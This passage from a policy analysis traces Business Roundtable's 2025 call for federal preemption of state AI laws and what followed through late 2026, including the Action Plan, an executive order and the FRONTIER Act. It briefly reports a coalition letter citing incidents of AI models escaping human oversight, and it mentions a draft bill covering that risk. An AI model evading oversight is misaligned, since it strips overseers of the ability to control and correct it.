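OpenAI's argument applies to costly federal rules as much as to state ones, because both would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It therefore supports light regulation, but it supports preemption only if the federal rules would be lighter than the state ones or better enforced abroad. Business Roundtable's complaint about fifty sets of rules, by contrast, is a reason to prefer one federal law, whatever its contents.

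The letter does not explain these omissions. Business Roundtable may have left these topics out because it needs positions its members can share. Some members probably own valuable copyrights while others train models on copyrighted material, and companies such as Apple and General Motors do business in China. This is speculation, and the association may have had other priorities.

### Does the difference between developers and deployers explain the requests?

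One interpretation is that companies asked for relief from the laws that would cost them most. OpenAI and Google, which were most exposed to bills like SB 1047, concentrated on rules for frontier models. Business Roundtable, whose members were more exposed to Colorado's AI Act, did not limit its request to those rules. Uber and JPMorgan also fit this pattern.

IBM fits this pattern less neatly because it develops models but still wanted general preemption. But it also sells AI to other businesses, so rules that burden its customers could reduce its sales. Its filing emphasizes regulating how companies use AI more than regulating the models themselves. TechNet is also hard to place, because its members include deployers in finance and online commerce, but its proposed moratorium would cover only laws on frontier development.

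The difference between developers and deployers probably helps explain Business Roundtable's broad request, but a handful of filings can't show how much. Anthropic fits this explanation worst. It was a frontier developer with much the same exposure to state safety laws as OpenAI, yet it focused on federal testing. A company's views about AI risk, or about which requests the administration would welcome, can evidently matter as much as its exposure to state law.

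Developers and deployers also have conflicting interests in who should be responsible when something goes wrong. Platformer reports that Google argued developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", and should instead give deployers the documentation they need to comply with the law. IBM and TechNet also wanted the law to separate the duties of developers and deployers. Business Roundtable asked for certainty for both groups without saying how to divide the duties. Its members include both developers and deployers, who may have found it easier to agree that states should not write the rules than on what the rules should be.

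### The rest of the docket

Other commenters wanted stronger protections or a role for the states. Biometric Update quotes the National Conference of State Legislatures, whose members would lose power under preemption, as saying that "intergovernmental collaboration is essential" to a strong plan. This does not explicitly oppose preemption, but it is hard to reconcile with a federal law that shuts states out. More than 400 people in the film industry, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission against weakening copyright protection. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* found that public, private and nonprofit commenters generally wanted the plan to prioritize risk management and human rights, whereas the technology companies' filings give quite a different impression.

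The six filings in the table can't show what respondents as a whole wanted, because they come from only about 0.06% of the 10,068 respondents on NITRD's docket page. They are prominent because large organizations wrote and publicized them. The Institute for Progress's database of recommendations doesn't count how many respondents supported each one.

Even a full count would be hard to interpret. The film industry's submission has over 400 signatures but would count once, while JPMorgan could be counted twice, in its own name and through Business Roundtable. Some filings also share text. TechNet and Anthropic both recommended speeding up permits by "accelerating reviews, enforcing timelines, and promoting" coordination between agencies, and Anthropic's letter is dated five days earlier. TechNet and OpenAI both described companies offering the government "learnings and access, where appropriate"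 in exchange for relief from state rules. The organizations may have coordinated, copied each other or worked from a common draft. In any of these cases, their matching requests are weaker evidence of broad support than if each organization had made them independently.

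## What became of the request after March 2025?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the preemption law Business Roundtable asked for. The White House took up preemption several times, but it could not override state AI laws as a class without Congress. The main frontier AI proposals in Congress by then would have let stronger state laws stand.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt in Congress, in May 2025, went further than anything in the letter. House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to their tax and spending bill, without federal rules to replace them. Colorado's AI Act would have remained law, but the state could not have enforced it until 2035.

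Budget bills of this kind must deal mainly with money, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funding. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent the Senate a letter of support signed by dozens of state and local chambers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate advocate, voted to remove it.

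Business Roundtable applauded the House's passage of the bill with the moratorium in May and the Senate's passage of it without the moratorium in July. The association evidently still supported the bill without the moratorium, but the titles of its two statements name only the bill, so they reveal little about its view of the moratorium itself.

### What the Action Plan did about state laws

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan did not ask Congress to preempt state AI laws. It made two recommendations about them:

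- The White House budget office should work with agencies that have discretionary AI-related funding, so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules may make it less effective.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) should evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "prudent" laws or the "burdensome" laws for which a state should lose funding.

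Neither recommendation changed what any company had to do. A state with a strict law might lose a grant, but a bank operating there would still have to comply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025) was therefore optimistic in crediting the plan with steps toward "fixing a regulatory landscape hobbled by conflicting state-level laws". Business Roundtable's reaction, included in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), praised the plan's efforts on infrastructure, permitting, workforce development and "clear frameworks", but did not mention state laws.

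### Did the letter influence the plan?

The plan matches some of the letter's requests much better than others.

| Request in the letter | What the Action Plan recommended | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal legislation with strong preemption | Limits on funding for some states and an FCC review | Weak |
| Faster permits for data centers, power and broadband | New exclusions from environmental review and wider use of a fast-track permitting program | Close |
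| Voluntary standards based on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework | More NIST work on standards, but also a revision of the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change | Partial |
| More usable government datasets | Data quality standards and secure access to restricted federal data | Close |
| An Export Control Advisory Board, and more analysis and consultation before new controls | Stricter enforcement, new controls on chipmaking components and pressure on allies to adopt similar controls | Weak, except on allies |

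The close matches are poor evidence of influence because many others wanted the same things. Before the comment period closed, Axios (2025) listed preemption, access to data, research funding and infrastructure among the common themes of the submissions. President Trump had ordered agencies to speed up energy permits in January, before the RFI came out, so the plan would probably have included permitting reform even if Business Roundtable had never written.

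Other commenters saw their own requests in the plan. In the White House's collection of reactions, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to the RFI, and the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors was pleased that the plan included several of its recommendations. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said that the plan reflected many core principles of the Chamber's submission. The plan could resemble all these submissions even if none of them changed an official's mind.

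A match on an unusual request would be better evidence of influence. The letter's most distinctive proposal was probably the Export Control Advisory Board, and the plan doesn't include it. The letter may still have persuaded officials on other subjects. To establish that, a researcher would need something like an early draft or an official's account connecting a passage in the plan to the letter.

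### The autumn 2025 letter

The Action Plan also called for a second RFI, on federal regulations that hold back AI. Business Roundtable's *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless began its recommendations with state laws. The association now said it "strongly supports broad federal preemption of state laws related to AI".

This is clearer than "strong preemption", but the letter is not consistent about scope. Elsewhere it refers to "certain state regulations" and "AI-specific" state laws. A state's general ban on hiring discrimination could be "related to AI" when an employer uses a model, but it isn't AI-specific. The association also wanted federal policy to take account of industries that states already regulate, such as insurance.

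In March, Business Roundtable had asked for federal AI legislation that would protect consumers. In the autumn it said that comprehensive legislation was unnecessary, and that the government could adopt "targeted guardrails" through a mix of laws, regulations and executive actions. This time it named some of them, suggesting that frontier developers publish model cards (short documents on a model's intended uses and test results), disclose evaluations and have safety and security frameworks. It also wanted a ban on knowingly deceiving the public with someone's image or voice.

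These suggestions partly fill the biggest gap in the March letter, but mostly for frontier models. For companies that use AI to make decisions about people, the association preferred guidance on how existing regulations apply, but it also wanted to loosen some of those regulations. It asked the Federal Reserve to clarify that its guidance on model risk, which examiners use to judge how banks test and monitor their models, does not cover generative AI or AI agents. If the government had granted both requests, a bank using a generative model would have faced fewer state rules and less federal supervision, while a conventional credit-scoring model would still have been under the guidance.

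### The executive order and the legislative framework

In November 2025, Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group (WLF 2026). Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. That attempt was failing by 2 December, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

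Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some funding from BEAD, a federal program to expand broadband access, but not from funding to build networks.

The order binds federal agencies, but a state law stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress preempts it. The task force also needs legal grounds for each challenge. It could argue, for instance, that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, but there is little federal AI law for a state law to conflict with. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) praised the order but said it was essential for Congress to make a national policy permanent.

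Business Roundtable's list of statements includes nothing on this order, though the association welcomed an executive order on shareholder voting advice the next day. It may have commented elsewhere, since the list also omits its reaction to the Action Plan.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for preemption and a "minimally burdensome national standard". This was the closest the administration had come to the letter's request that it work with Congress on a national framework, but the recommendations did not bind Congress. Business Roundtable welcomed the framework the same day. Kristen Silverberg, then the group's president and chief operating officer, said that a federal law avoiding a patchwork would give businesses "the certainty [they] need to invest, innovate and deploy AI", and called for bipartisan legislation.

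### The Great American AI Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors meant to preempt California's law on disclosing training data and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. The draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering risks such as a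 model evading human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft was closer to Google's and OpenAI's March 2025 requests than to Business Roundtable's. It would have left the Colorado and California rules on automated hiring and firing decisions in place, so a retailer or manufacturer would have gained very little. Its revenue threshold also conflicted with the association's autumn letter, which said rules should apply to companies of every size.

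The line between development and use is unclear. If a state barred chatbots from encouraging self-harm, the law would concern how a chatbot behaves with users, but a developer might have to retrain the model to comply, and could argue in court that the state was regulating development. Some safety groups similarly complained that the provision would apply more broadly than its sponsors suggested.

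Groups from industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). TechNet, which had proposed a moratorium in 2025, was more positive and said the draft should advance the debate on national rules.

### The arguments over preemption

State officials of both parties had opposed preemption since the moratorium was proposed. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general urged Congress to reject the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. They objected mainly that Congress would remove existing protections without providing any of its own.

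That objection is weaker against the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which did contain federal duties. Critics instead questioned whether those duties were worth the preemption of state law. A coalition of advocacy groups argued in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) that Congress could pass the draft's worthwhile parts without a ban on state regulation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged that its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful on balance.

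Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement reported by Roll Call that the draft would stop states from responding to new harms in a fast-moving field. The three-year limit reduces this problem, but three years is a long time in AI, and Congress might extend it.

Industry groups argue that preemption would speed up AI adoption as well as spare companies the cost of complying with differing rules. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this, or 94%, would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It depends heavily on them because few state laws placed specific duties on private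 companies at the time. Future state laws could slow adoption more, but nobody can measure their effect yet.

The compliance argument is stronger, but it supports preempting rules that conflict with or duplicate each other. It doesn't show that Congress should preempt a state rule on a subject federal law doesn't cover.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors said in a summary, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules,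 which was also Business Roundtable's argument.

The bill did not get a House floor vote that summer, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no other AI bill had either. On 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), a coalition urged senators to set strong minimum federal standards and let states go further. The signers, who included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, cited that summer's incidents of AI models escaping human oversight.

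On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by early December.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two other proposals that followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

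A frontier developer could therefore face both a demanding federal law and stricter state laws. The proposals don't deal with state rules on hiring or lending, so they would change little for most of Business Roundtable's members. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, in a House with a Democratic majority. Preemption was still in dispute on 1 December, when a Utah legislator, CCIA's president and a privacy advocate debated it at a Washington conference (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

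### What the association did in Washington

None of Business Roundtable's statements through August 2026 has a title about the Obernolte-Trahan draft or the FRONTIER Act. In its last listed statement on AI, from 2 June, the group welcomed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

The lobbying record is only slightly more informative. Legis1, a company that sells lobbying data, reports that the association hired the firm Sightline Advocacy in March, apparently of 2025. The stated subject was "artificial intelligence and cybersecurity", which could include preemption. Legis1 also lists AI governance among the subjects of the association's own lobbying in early 2025. Federal disclosures list subjects and bills but not the lobbyist's position, so even a filing that mentioned preemption would not show what the association asked for in private.

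Preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Among other organizations lobbying on AI that year, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55, according to a count by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

In November 2026, seven large companies that use AI formed a separate group, America's AI Deployer Council. They included General Motors and JPMorgan Chase, both of which had been on Business Roundtable's board list around the time of the letter. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports the companies' complaint that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy.

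John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave Mills two examples of its concerns. AI developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, and an emergency shutdown of a model could disrupt companies that have built it into critical systems. Preempting state laws would solve neither problem. To solve the first, developers would need to disclose more to these businesses, which either Congress or a state could require.
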